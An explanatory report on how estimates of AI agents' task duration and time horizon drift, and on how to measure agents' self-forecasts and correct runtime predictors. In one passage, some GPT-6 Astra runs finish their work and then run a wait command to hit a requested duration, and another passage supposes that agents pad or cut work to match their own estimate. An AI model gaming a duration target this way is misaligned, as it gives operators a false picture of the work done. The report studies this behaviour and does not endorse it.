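# How estimates of AI task duration and capability go out of date, and how to measure and correct the drift

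## What is estimated, and why the estimates age

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, such as running commands, reading files and checking results. Software called the harness gives the model tools, carries out its actions and sets its limits. People who give work to an agent want to know how long it will take so they can book machines, set a deadline or cap the bill. Developers, safety researchers and governments also want to know how long a task an agent can manage, because that affects which jobs it could take over and what harm it could do unsupervised. People answer both questions from experience with past models, users and tests. All three change within months, so the answers go out of date.

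### Runtime, human time and time horizon

Suppose a programming task takes an engineer four hours and an agent twelve minutes. The twelve minutes are the agent's *runtime*, the clock time an AI system takes over a task. The four hours are the task's *human time*, the time a skilled person needs for it without AI help. Human time measures the task's length, and it stays at four hours whether the agent finishes in twelve minutes, runs all night or fails. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this scale is attractive because any task fits on it, whereas scores on one test of AI ability don't translate into scores on the next.

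A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of each model's success rate against human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%.

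So a four-hour time horizon describes tasks that take people four hours, not how long the agent works. METR makes this point in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries its measurements, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It gives no exact runtimes because they vary so much with the setup and the company serving the model. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every task at the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at roughly a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

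How long a task takes a human depends heavily on who is timed. METR mostly hires professionals with about five years' experience who have never seen the project before, and averages the times of those who succeed. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's internal programming tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. If the engineer with the four-hour task is such a contractor, the maintainer might need 13 to 48 minutes. The agent's twelve minutes is far less than the contractor's time but close to the low end of the maintainer's range.

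Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR (2026) reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly.

Runtime depends on the whole setup running the model, as well as on the model and the task. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of a model writing 200 tokens of code (a token is a word or part of one), which takes about 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through a provider's network service, and 20 on a consumer graphics card with a compressed copy of the model. Some providers now sell the same model at more than one speed.

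### Where the estimates come from

The easiest way to get a runtime estimate is to ask the model. Its answer draws on training text, which includes a great deal about how long tasks take people. Garikaparthi points out that a model can learn human durations from that text, and can read the current time if someone supplies it, but has no access to its own generation speed. On 68 short tasks, GPT-5's median estimate was about six times the real duration. A model's original training text also can't include measurements of its speed in service, because those can only be made once the model exists. Unless someone supplies newer information, the model has to guess from how long people or earlier models took.

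An operator with records of past runs can do better by fitting a predictor to them. Each record might include the task type, codebase size, model, harness and minutes taken. A regression, or just a table of medians, turns the description of a new task into a forecast, such as twelve minutes with a one-in-ten chance of exceeding thirty. The predictor is at least fitted to the right quantity, because the records contain agents' runtimes rather than people's working hours. But those runtimes reflect the agents the operator was using at the time and the tasks its users happened to request.

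A capability trend tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The analyst plots each leading model's time horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a line through the points. The slope gives the *doubling time*, the period in which the time horizon of the best models doubles. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. By extending the line, they forecast a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. The month is the time a human would need for the work, and the forecast doesn't estimate how long an agent would take.

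### Three kinds of drift

Statisticians call a process *non-stationary* when it changes over time, so that past data misrepresent the present. Write $x$ for the kind of task and $y$ for the outcome, which might be a runtime or a success. The probability of seeing a particular pair splits into two parts:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

$P(x)$ is the mix of tasks, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the distribution of outcomes for a given kind of task. Either can change without the other changing.

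*Covariate shift* is a change in the mix of tasks while the outcome for each kind of task stays the same. Suppose a coding agent takes 5 minutes to fix a bug and 60 to move a program to a new framework. If one job in ten is a framework move, the average runtime is 10.5 minutes. As users come to trust the agent, they give it more framework moves. When these reach four jobs in ten, the average is 27 minutes, although the agent is as fast as before at both kinds of job. A predictor that treats the two kinds separately would still be right about each, but a budget based on the old average would be too low by a factor of more than two and a half.

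In *concept drift* the outcome changes for the same kind of task, for instance because a new model is faster or slower. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, give a sense of the size. They ran three agents on the same 222 tasks with no time limit. The median runtime was 6 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 minutes for its later GPT-6 Astra, both in OpenAI's Codex harness, and 13 minutes for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness. A team that moved from Sol to Astra and kept its old predictor would probably find its forecasts too short, although its users were asking for the same things. (These are single runs per task, and the agents reached the researchers through several services of differing speed, so the gaps aren't purely the models' doing.)

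*Measurement drift* is a change in the test, the scoring or the statistical method rather than in the systems measured. If a team used to start the timer when a job joined the queue and now starts it when the agent begins work, it will record shorter runtimes even if the agent works no faster. Time horizons have had several such changes. METR enlarged its set of tasks between the first and second editions of its measurements, and in March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same model may have different horizons on the old and new sets.

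In practice, different kinds of drift can occur together. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, for tasks estimated to take a human two to four hours. That looks like concept drift, with agents getting better at tasks of the same length. But success also varied widely with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. According to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. Some of the doubling could therefore be covariate shift, but we can't tell how much from the two percentages alone.

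### Why more old data does not help

Every estimate also carries random error, the luck of which runs or tasks happened to be in the sample. Collecting more data is the standard cure. To see why it fails against drift, take an operator who estimates today's typical runtime by averaging $n$ past runs. It is easiest to work in logarithms, so that errors become multiples. The expected squared error is

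$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + b^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the scatter of single runs and $b$ is the gap between the old typical value and the present one. The first term shrinks as $n$ grows (if the runs are independent; a thousand runs on one codebase are worth fewer than a thousand). There is no $n$ in the second term.

If single runs scatter by a factor of two, a hundred runs pin down the typical runtime to within about 7%, and ten thousand to within 0.7%. If the operator then switches to a model that takes half as long, both estimates are too high by a factor of two. The larger sample gives a much narrower margin of error but does not correct for the change of model.

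When a quantity changes steadily, adding older data can make the estimate worse. For example, a quantity might double every seven months and be measured a hundred times a month, with the same scatter. The average of the past month then has a random error of about 7% and is 5% too low, because it lags the present by half a month. Averaging a full year of measurements cuts the random error to 2%, but the typical measurement is then six months old, so the average is too low by a factor of 1.8.

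A constant bias in the human task times multiplies all the time horizons by the same number, which shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. METR's stronger human testers may have worked on the harder tasks, a bias that might change the slope but that the analysis could not test.

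### How large the error from age becomes

For a quantity that grows exponentially, the cost of leaving an estimate alone is easy to work out. Let the time horizon of the best available model be $H_0$ on the day of the estimate, and let it double every $D$ months. After $t$ months it has gone through $t/D$ doublings:

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$$

The unchanged estimate is still $H_0$. Dividing the current horizon by $H_0$ gives $2^{t/D}$, the factor by which age has made the estimate too low. The starting value cancels out, so the error is the same multiple whether the horizon began at ten minutes or ten hours.

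With the seven-month doubling time of Kwa and colleagues, a six-month-old estimate is too low by a factor of $2^{6/7}$, or about 1.8. With $D = 3.6$ months, roughly twice as fast, the factor is $2^{6/3.6}$, or about 3.2. After a year, the two factors are about 3.3 and 10. Researchers disagree about the current doubling time, and correcting with the wrong $D$ can leave part of the error. If someone scales a six-month-old figure up by 1.8 when the true factor is 3.2, the result is still too low by a factor of about 1.75.

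These factors are large even compared with the random error. METR's error bars have historically run to about a factor of two in each direction, and an estimate becomes wrong by that much through age alone after one doubling time. For some recent models the random error is larger. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. At a seven-month doubling time, an estimate would take about 17 months to go out of date by a factor of 5.5, the ratio of 66 to 12.

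The formula applies to statements about the *best current* model, which go out of date as better models are released. A measurement of a particular model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, does not age in this way, though it is still subject to random error and to later corrections of the method. The early version of the METR paper put the horizon of current frontier models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. In the later version, retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the example in the same sentence is OpenAI's o3, at about 110 minutes. According to METR's log of updates, it added the two models to its results twelve days apart, in April 2025. Progress comes in jumps as models are released, and $2^{t/D}$ describes the average over many releases, so it can be well off over a few weeks.

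It also holds only while growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. This is decent evidence that growth was exponential in those years, but it doesn't guarantee that later growth will be. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and suggests that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, while beyond that range difficulty rises with length. If so, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. A model line that improved at an even pace would then lengthen its horizon quickly up to about 30 minutes and more slowly after that, so $D$ would not be constant.

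A doubling time from one set of tasks also may not apply to another. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons on those companies' real work are far shorter than the test trend implies and, at OpenAI, have grown much more slowly. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools, and he compares both figures with an extrapolation, not a direct measurement, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Still, updating an old estimate for a particular workplace requires a doubling time from similar work, which is seldom available.

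Nobody has established such a law for runtimes. The median runtime on the same tasks rose from 6 minutes with GPT-5.6 Sol to 10 minutes with GPT-6 Astra, and a faster serving mode could lower it again within a day without a change of model. A runtime predictor may stay accurate for a year or fail on the day of an upgrade. The operator can't calculate a correction from the predictor's age, and so has to compare its forecasts with new runs.

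## Testing what AI agents believe about their own running time

An operator who wants to compare forecasts with new runs can get the forecasts most easily from the agent itself. To test the agent's answers, the operator asks it how long a task will take, runs the task, asks it afterwards how long the task took, and compares both answers with a clock that the agent doesn't control.

### How to run the test

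Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ask for the forecast in one session and run the task in a fresh one that doesn't mention time. They remove any time limits that came with the tasks, because a run that hits a limit shows only that the agent would have taken at least that long. A timer outside the sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which the agent works) starts when the agent receives the task and stops when its session ends. The agent can look up the time from inside, but it can't see or change the recorded runtime. Afterwards the researchers copy the finished session and ask the copy how long the task took, which lets them ask about the same run several times or with different information.

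The sessions are separate because an estimate can change the run it is meant to predict. An agent that writes "about 20 minutes" at the start keeps that estimate in its context, and it may stop early or find more to check in order to match it. A stated duration can have that effect. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told GPT-6 Astra how long to work, it finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs. If Astra treated its own estimate the same way, a same-session test would greatly overstate how well it can predict its running time.

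Not every agent behaves like this. In an early study, GPT-5.5 had to print an estimate of its running time as its first line and then rebuild a program from its compiled version. Its estimates averaged 72 minutes but its runs averaged 17.5, so it didn't keep working to fill the time it had estimated. But nobody ran the same model with and without the estimate, so the size of the effect is unknown.

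The comparison should use ratios rather than minutes. Missing by 20 minutes is trivial for a five-hour job and hopeless for a five-minute one. Let $F_i$ be the forecast for task $i$, $T_i$ the measured runtime, and $e_i = \ln(F_i/T_i)$. Two averages over the $n$ tasks then describe the errors:

$$\text{bias} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i\Big), \qquad \text{typical miss} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |e_i|\Big)$$

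If an agent's forecast is three times too high for one task and three times too low for another, its bias is 1 and its typical miss is 3. A third number is the slope $\beta$ of a line fitted on the log scale:

$$\ln F_i = \alpha + \beta \ln T_i + \varepsilon_i$$

A slope of 1 means forecasts grow in proportion to runtimes, and a slope of 0 means the fitted forecast is the same for short and long tasks. Forecasts that are always ten times too high also have a slope of 1, so readers need both the slope and the bias to judge forecasts.

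Even a perfect forecaster would show some error, because an agent takes a different time on each attempt. If repeated runs of a task scatter by a factor of 1.5, a forecast of exactly the median is typically off by a factor of about 1.4. Running each task several times would measure this minimum error. AgentTime, a benchmark by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, has only one run per task and agent, so the errors it reports include some random variation between runs.

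### Short tasks and misleading pairs

Garikaparthi's 68 tasks range from printing "hello world" to writing a regular-expression engine, and include summaries, puzzles and stories. The models took 1 to 90 seconds on most of them. Garikaparthi's main finding, that estimates were 4 to 7 times too high, holds only for the two OpenAI models. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the real duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times (the means were 7.0 and 4.4). Two small open models underestimated, with median estimates of 0.55 times the real duration for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 times for Qwen3-8B.

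The OpenAI models' estimates correlated with the true durations, at 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.35 for GPT-4o. The open models' estimates had no detectable relation to the true durations. OLMo's estimates were 1.8 times the true duration on easy tasks and less than half of it on very hard ones.

Scheduling two jobs may only require knowing which will take longer. The models almost always identified the longer task in random pairs, but the durations usually differed by a factor of two to four, and a rule such as "code takes longer than summaries" was often enough. Garikaparthi therefore picked 26 pairs that were harder to rank. In 11 of them, the task that sounds harder finishes first. For example, FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise, took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables, which sounds easier, took 20.3 seconds.

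GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of these 11 pairs. Random guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time, and Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 judges duration by apparent difficulty. That's plausible, but the evidence is weak. The other three models scored between 45% and 55% on the same pairs, and if all four guessed at random, at least one would do as badly as GPT-5 about 12% of the time. Three of the pairs also differ by half a second or less, so a wrong answer on those wouldn't matter for scheduling.

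Garikaparthi then gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six jobs that needed tools, such as building a web page or debugging a project with several files. The reported errors of 5 to 10 times describe GPT-5 fairly well. It took about a minute on each job, and its forecasts were 5.9 to 9.5 times too high on five jobs and 26 times too high on the sixth. GPT-4o's forecasts were 11 and 15 times too high on two jobs that it ended within seconds, and between 0.4 and 2 times the runtime on the other four. Those four runs lasted between 609 and 616 seconds, which suggests that a time limit cut them off. If so, they are weak evidence of how well GPT-4o forecasts its running time.

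GPT-4o's answers after the event were much worse. It put some of its ten-minute runs at 30 seconds.

### Forecasts for longer work

AgentTime draws its 222 tasks from 18 existing tests, so it covers exam questions, office software, web research, programming and the training of small models. The agents making its forecasts are newer than Garikaparthi's.

| Agent | Median runtime | Median forecast | Forecasts too high | Bias | Typical miss | Slope |
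|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 6 min | 15 min | 83% | 3× | 3.8× | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 10 min | 15 min | 66% | 1.4× | 2.9× | 1.12 |
| Fable 5.1 (Claude Code) | 13 min | 15 min | 63% | 1.3× | 2.6× | 0.89 |

The forecasts are mostly too high, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. All three slopes are close to 1, so the agents' forecasts increase roughly in proportion to the length of the job. Sol's larger error comes mainly from consistent overestimation. If its errors are roughly bell-shaped on the log scale, dividing every forecast by three would reduce its typical miss from 3.8 to about 2.6, level with Fable. The same correction would hardly help Fable, whose forecasts are nearly right on average but whose errors vary widely from task to task.

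A typical error of a factor of 2.6 is still large for anyone booking machine time, because a job forecast to take 15 minutes might well take 6 minutes or 40.

Giving agents more information about a task doesn't seem to improve their forecasts of how long they will take. In an early study with Opus 5 and Sol, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared forecasts from the task text alone, from the text with the program's documentation, and from a session in which the agent could also try things out. Neither agent's forecasts became consistently better with more information, and Sol predicted longer times.

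An agent can forecast its running time well and still be bad at running for a requested time. Fable had the best forecasts of the three but was the worst at keeping to the requested duration. It finished within 5% of the request in 4% of runs, compared with 39% for Sol. Astra's runtimes typically missed the requested duration by a factor of 1.18, while its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9. An agent can also reach the requested time by waiting instead of working. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to have finished and then ran a command that made it wait.

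### Looking back on a finished run

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested what agents can recall by asking them how long their finished runs had taken. The runs covered 23 tasks, and each agent was asked twice in each of five conditions. The answers were almost exact when the agent had a tool that reports elapsed time. They changed little when the agent had only its usual tools, had no tools, or received a plain transcript of its session.

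Removing timestamps and other time cues from the transcript made the answers much worse. Sol's typical miss rose from 1.07 to 5.38, and Astra's and Fable's reached about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short exam questions. Without those questions, the typical misses were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable.

So the agents seem to work out the elapsed time from the many cues in the session, such as the run times that test programs print and the file listings that show when the agent created each file. The experiment doesn't show exactly how much these cues contribute, because this condition also left out the models' hidden reasoning, whose length is itself a clue. Astra at first gave no number in 29 of its 46 answers in this condition, and the researchers had to ask again.

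The number of events in a transcript is a crude measure, but it tracks runtime about as well as the agents' own reports after the run. In an early study of 200 runs per harness, the event count had a correlation with runtime of 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex, compared with 0.86 and 0.48 for the agents' reports.

### Which explanations fit

One explanation is that models repeat the human durations in their training text. If so, their forecasts should be too high, since agents are usually faster than people, and should rise with how big a task sounds. The OpenAI models in Garikaparthi's test and all three agents in AgentTime did forecast too high. Evidence for the second prediction comes from the earlier agents Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which forecast roughly an hour and a half for most of the program-rebuilding tasks, regardless of how long the tasks took.

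But OLMo and Qwen also learned from human text, and their median estimates were too low. The newer models don't simply repeat human durations either. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked how long a skilled professional would take, Fable 5's estimates were about four times longer than those for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer. If these models start from human durations, they shorten them, but not by enough. A better test would use tasks that take people equally long but take the agent very different times, and check whether the agent's forecasts stay the same or change with its own running time.

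Another explanation is the training cutoff, because a model has to guess its own speed from what it learned about earlier models. If so, its estimates should not adjust fully when its speed changes. Garikaparthi changed GPT-5's speed by varying how much it reasoned before answering. The median estimate was 7.8 times too high at the lowest reasoning setting and 3.8 times too high at the highest. Garikaparthi thinks longer reasoning brought the actual running times closer to the estimates without making the model better at predicting them.

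The same experiment on Qwen is harder to interpret. Its thinking mode produced three to five times as much text and took proportionally longer, yet the median ratio of estimate to runtime fell only from 0.78 to 0.59. Garikaparthi takes this as a sign that the model ignores the time its own reasoning takes. But if the estimates had stayed the same, the ratio should have fallen by a factor of three to five, so they must have lengthened too. Even if the estimates had clearly failed to keep up, that wouldn't show that the training cutoff was the cause, because a model that doesn't know its current settings would make the same mistake however recent its training text was. AgentTime can't settle this either. It suggests that agents may learn typical tool durations from timestamps in the training data, or may assume some speed of generation, and says that its experiments don't separate the two.

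The lack of a clock is a good explanation for agents' errors in recalling how long a job took, because they were almost exactly right with a clock and badly wrong without time cues. It is a much weaker explanation for their forecasting errors, because a clock can't show in advance how long a job will take. Codex and Claude Code both let agents look up the time, but their forecasts were still off by factors of 2.6 to 3.8.

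An agent that can see the time may still fail to act on it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) uses the term *temporal blindness* for agents' failure to account for the time that passes between messages. Its dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, such as share prices, hotel bookings and published regulations. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from earlier messages or by looking the facts up again. The researchers made three versions of every conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the last message, and asked people whether the agent should check again. They kept the 3,016 cases in which the answer was clear.

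The researchers then gave the same choice to 18 models. The score is the average of a model's accuracy on cases where people wanted a fresh lookup and its accuracy on cases where they didn't, so guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%, and most looked things up more often whether or not people thought it necessary. A timestamp appeared in the Qwen3 models' written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases. TicToc tests decisions about stale facts rather than estimates of runtime, and its models are older than AgentTime's, so it is only indirect evidence about the clock explanation.

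Experiments with deadlines give similar evidence. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. When GPT-5.1-chat-latest learned the time limit only at the start, 4% of negotiations ended in a deal. A countdown at every turn raised this to 32%. Replacing the countdown with a note to act with urgency, which gave no information about time, produced even more deals. The model was able to negotiate, since it reached a deal in at least 98% of cases when the limit was a number of turns. So part of the difficulty is in acting on what it knows about the time.

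That leaves hardware and harness, which affect the runtime without appearing in the task description. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 tasks, with a requested duration each time. Fable's runs were typically 1.7 times as long in Codex as in Claude Code, and Astra's were 1.07 times as long in Claude Code as in Codex. On the exam questions Fable generated text equally fast in both harnesses but wrote about 1.6 times as much in Codex. (The swapped runs also went through a different service, which may account for part of the gap.)

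A forecast that ignores the harness can't be right in both harnesses, but factors of 1.07 and 1.7 are well below the agents' typical errors. Hardware can matter more, and in Garikaparthi's example it made a fivefold difference. But hardware can't explain why Fable's forecasts scatter so widely from task to task, because a slower machine would lengthen all the runs by roughly the same factor.

Much of the error in recall therefore comes from the lack of a clock. Errors in forecasts come both from agents lacking current information about their own speed and from their having learned durations from human work. Existing experiments don't show how much each cause contributes.

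### From one date to a series

All these studies measure miscalibration at one date. An agent whose forecasts are three times too high may have had the same bias a year ago, in which case dividing by three would go on working. To show drift, someone has to repeat the test on successive models, with the same tasks, wording, harness and timer. The change in bias then splits into two parts:

$$\Delta \ln(\text{bias}) = \Delta\,\overline{\ln F} - \Delta\,\overline{\ln T}$$

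Here $\Delta$ is the change from one model to the next, and the bar is an average over tasks. The first term is the change in the models' forecasts, and the second is the change in how long they actually take. The bias can fall because the forecasts have improved or merely because the new model is slower.

The change from Sol to Astra looks like the second case. The bias fell from 3 to 1.4 as the runs became longer, but the median forecast stayed at 15 minutes. A faster successor could raise the bias again.

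Garikaparthi's results contain another such pair, GPT-4o and GPT-5, tested on identical tasks and prompts. GPT-5 was better at distinguishing long tasks from short ones, with a correlation between estimated and true durations of 0.55, up from 0.35, but its median overestimate was 6.1 times, up from 3.6. A correction factor fitted to GPT-4o would have left GPT-5's median estimate about 1.7 times too high.

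Comparison with the older agents in AgentTime suggests a larger improvement, but the evidence is weak. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had slopes of 0.24 and 0.19, compared with 0.89 to 1.12 for the latest three agents. However, the earlier tests used only program-rebuilding tasks, and the agents gave their estimates in the same session as the work. A narrower range of runtimes can also lower the slope, because chance then accounts for more of the difference between tasks. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko keep the two sets of results separate. Runtimes on these tasks did change, though. GPT-5.5 averaged 17.5 minutes, while its successor, Sol, often stopped after about 30.

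A repeated test also needs a stable reference, because a model can change while its name stays the same. When Sehgal and colleagues retested GPT-5.1-chat-latest several months later, the countdown condition produced deals in 23% of negotiations, down from 32%, with 300 negotiations each time. That drop is larger than chance would easily explain. They also had to drop Qwen3-8B from their follow-up, because the original service no longer offered it and a replacement setup didn't reproduce the earlier results. To deal with these changes, they reran the old conditions alongside every new one. In a test of runtime forecasts, that means rerunning an old model, ideally one with fixed weights on the operator's own hardware, each time a new model is tested. If the old model's results have changed, the cause lies in the serving setup or the test, and the new model's results should be treated with caution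 too.

The number of tasks determines how small a change the test can detect. The typical errors in AgentTime imply that single forecasts scatter around the agent's bias by a factor of about 3.3. With 222 tasks for each of two models, the test could detect a change in bias of about 25%, but with 23 tasks the bias would have to roughly double.

### What improves the estimates

Clocks have the clearest effect, but only for time that has already passed. In AgentTime, an elapsed-time tool made recall almost exact. During a task, the benefit depends on the model. The countdown raised GPT-4.1's share of completed deals from 45% to 72%, but Sehgal and colleagues found a statistically reliable gain in only five of the ten model setups they tried. Some of the others rarely reached a deal, so their results are weak evidence about timing.

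Telling a model to keep track of time on its own is less dependable than giving it a countdown. In the follow-up tests, the instruction raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest from 2% to 36%, more than the countdown did. But it raised GPT-4.1 only from 43% to 56%, compared with 70% with a countdown, and GPT-5-mini fell from 16% to 14%.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether prompts and training could improve models' decisions about whether to look something up again. A general reminder that time passes had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped advanced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but few others. Further training on people's preferences produced large gains in every model they trained, including on scenarios left out of the training. These were open models with at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Nobody has shown that such training also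 improves estimates of runtime.

Feedback from past runs is the most direct remedy for inaccurate forecasts. Garikaparthi had GPT-5 estimate and carry out five tasks, told it how far off it had been on one of them, and then gave it five different tasks. Its average overestimate fell from a factor of 13.2 to 2.3, though some of that drop may come from the change in tasks rather than the feedback. Individual estimates were still off by factors of 2 to 4. Garikaparthi recommends that operators log real durations and look up similar tasks instead of asking the model, but did not test how much better that works.

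## Detecting and correcting drift in a runtime predictor

An operator can make simple runtime predictions by looking up how long similar tasks took, and can fit a better predictor with a few hundred logged runs. The operator then needs to notice when new runs no longer match the forecasts, and to correct the forecasts before there are enough new runs to fit a new predictor. Most methods for this come from factory quality control and general statistics, and few were developed for AI agents.

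### Fitting a predictor to logged runs

The predictor should estimate the logarithm of the runtime, so that errors are measured as ratios. With base 2, an error of 1 means the prediction is off by a factor of two. If the predictor were trained on runtimes in minutes, a few very long runs would dominate the fit.

Token counts give a rough idea of how much run times vary, because a run that reads and writes more text usually takes longer. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues from GitHub. The run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in the extreme case 30 times as many. Tasks that used more tokens also varied more from run to run.

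With this much scatter, a single average is of little use. Suppose runtimes have a median of 20 minutes and scatter by a factor of two. The mean is then about 25 minutes, and one run in ten takes longer than 49. Someone planning a typical job wants the 20, and someone setting a deadline wants the 49. A predictor can forecast such quantiles directly. For quantile $q$, log runtime $y$ and forecast $\hat y$, the fit minimises

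$$L_q(y,\hat y)=\begin{cases} q\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y\ge\hat y\\ (1-q)\,(\hat y-y) & \text{if } y<\hat y\end{cases}$$

At $q = 0.9$, a forecast that is too low is penalized nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best forecast is the runtime that nine runs in ten stay under. Quantiles can also be converted from logarithms back to minutes without adjustment, whereas a mean needs a correction.

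Besides the task type, codebase size, model version and harness, the inputs should include the effort setting (how much the model reasons before it acts). Human time is a fairly weak input. On the same 500 tasks, Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between experts' estimates of human time and the tokens that agents used. Of the tasks that experts put at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task they put at over an hour.

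Runs that hit a time limit need special treatment. If the harness stops every run at 30 minutes in the example above, about 28% of runs reach the limit. An operator who drops them will get a median of 15.6 minutes from the rest, and a 90th percentile of 26 minutes instead of 49. Recording them as 30-minute runs gives the right median but puts the 90th percentile at 30. Statisticians call a run that stopped at a limit $c$ *censored*. A fit can still learn from such runs by maximising

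$$\sum_{\text{finished}} \ln f(y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \sum_{\text{stopped}} \ln\big(1 - F(\log_2 c_i \mid x_i)\big)$$

where $f$ is the assumed density of log runtimes for a task described by $x$, and $F$ is the probability of finishing by a given time. A finished run counts through its exact runtime, and a stopped run through the probability of lasting at least that long.

With 28% of runs stopped, the logged data determine quantiles only up to the 72nd percentile, and the formula's estimates above that depend on the assumed shape of the curve. The method also assumes that a run's stopping time shows only that the run would have taken longer. This holds for a fixed time limit but not when a user kills runs that look stuck.

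### How a fitted predictor copes with a different model

In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) built a predictor of this general kind for tokens. They collected 11,712 runs by six models on 240 tasks in two harnesses, fitted collections of decision trees to them, and added separate fits for the 5th and 95th percentiles. The predictor revises its forecast after each call to the model. These revisions take about 33 milliseconds in total per programming run, and the median programming run lasts 129 seconds.

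Forecasts before the run were fairly rough. For GPT-5.4 on the programming tasks, they were off by an average of 144,000 tokens, or 30% of average use. The agent's own estimate, made after it had looked around the codebase, was off by 152,000. Across all tasks and models, TokenCast's error averaged 2.2% higher than the best of four rival methods before the start, and 28% lower once calls had begun to finish. The comparison is demanding because the best rival could be a different one each time. Most of TokenCast's advantage therefore came from data gathered during the run.

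The intervals were also too narrow before any drift. On tasks that the researchers ran repeatedly, the initial 90% intervals contained only 82% of the outcomes. If an operator sees 82% coverage after an upgrade, the upgrade may not be the cause.

In the tests most relevant to drift, Ouyang and colleagues trained the predictor on five models and applied it to the sixth. It did about as well as a constant forecast, the sixth model's median. When predicting the tokens of a single call, the predictor's error was 1.02 times that of the constant with no data from the sixth model, and 0.95 times with 20 of its tasks. This was an easy test, since the predictor is given the input, which makes up most of a call's tokens. For the output still to come in a whole task, the ratio stayed between 1.01 and 1.07 with up to 20 of the sixth model's tasks and reached 0.98 with all of its tasks.

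Changing the harness increased the error more. For whole-task predictions made before the task started in the OpenHands harness, the predictor's error was 0.83 times that of the constant when it was trained on OpenHands runs. When it was trained on runs from the other harness, its error was 1.04 times that of the constant, which is slightly worse.

Changing GPT-5.4's effort setting to turn off reasoning lowered median use from 273,000 to 238,000 tokens. The old predictor's errors on single calls were then 37% larger than those of a predictor fitted to the new setting, but data from 20 tasks at the new setting removed nearly all of the difference. The old predictor still forecast the tokens remaining in a whole task as well as the new one did.

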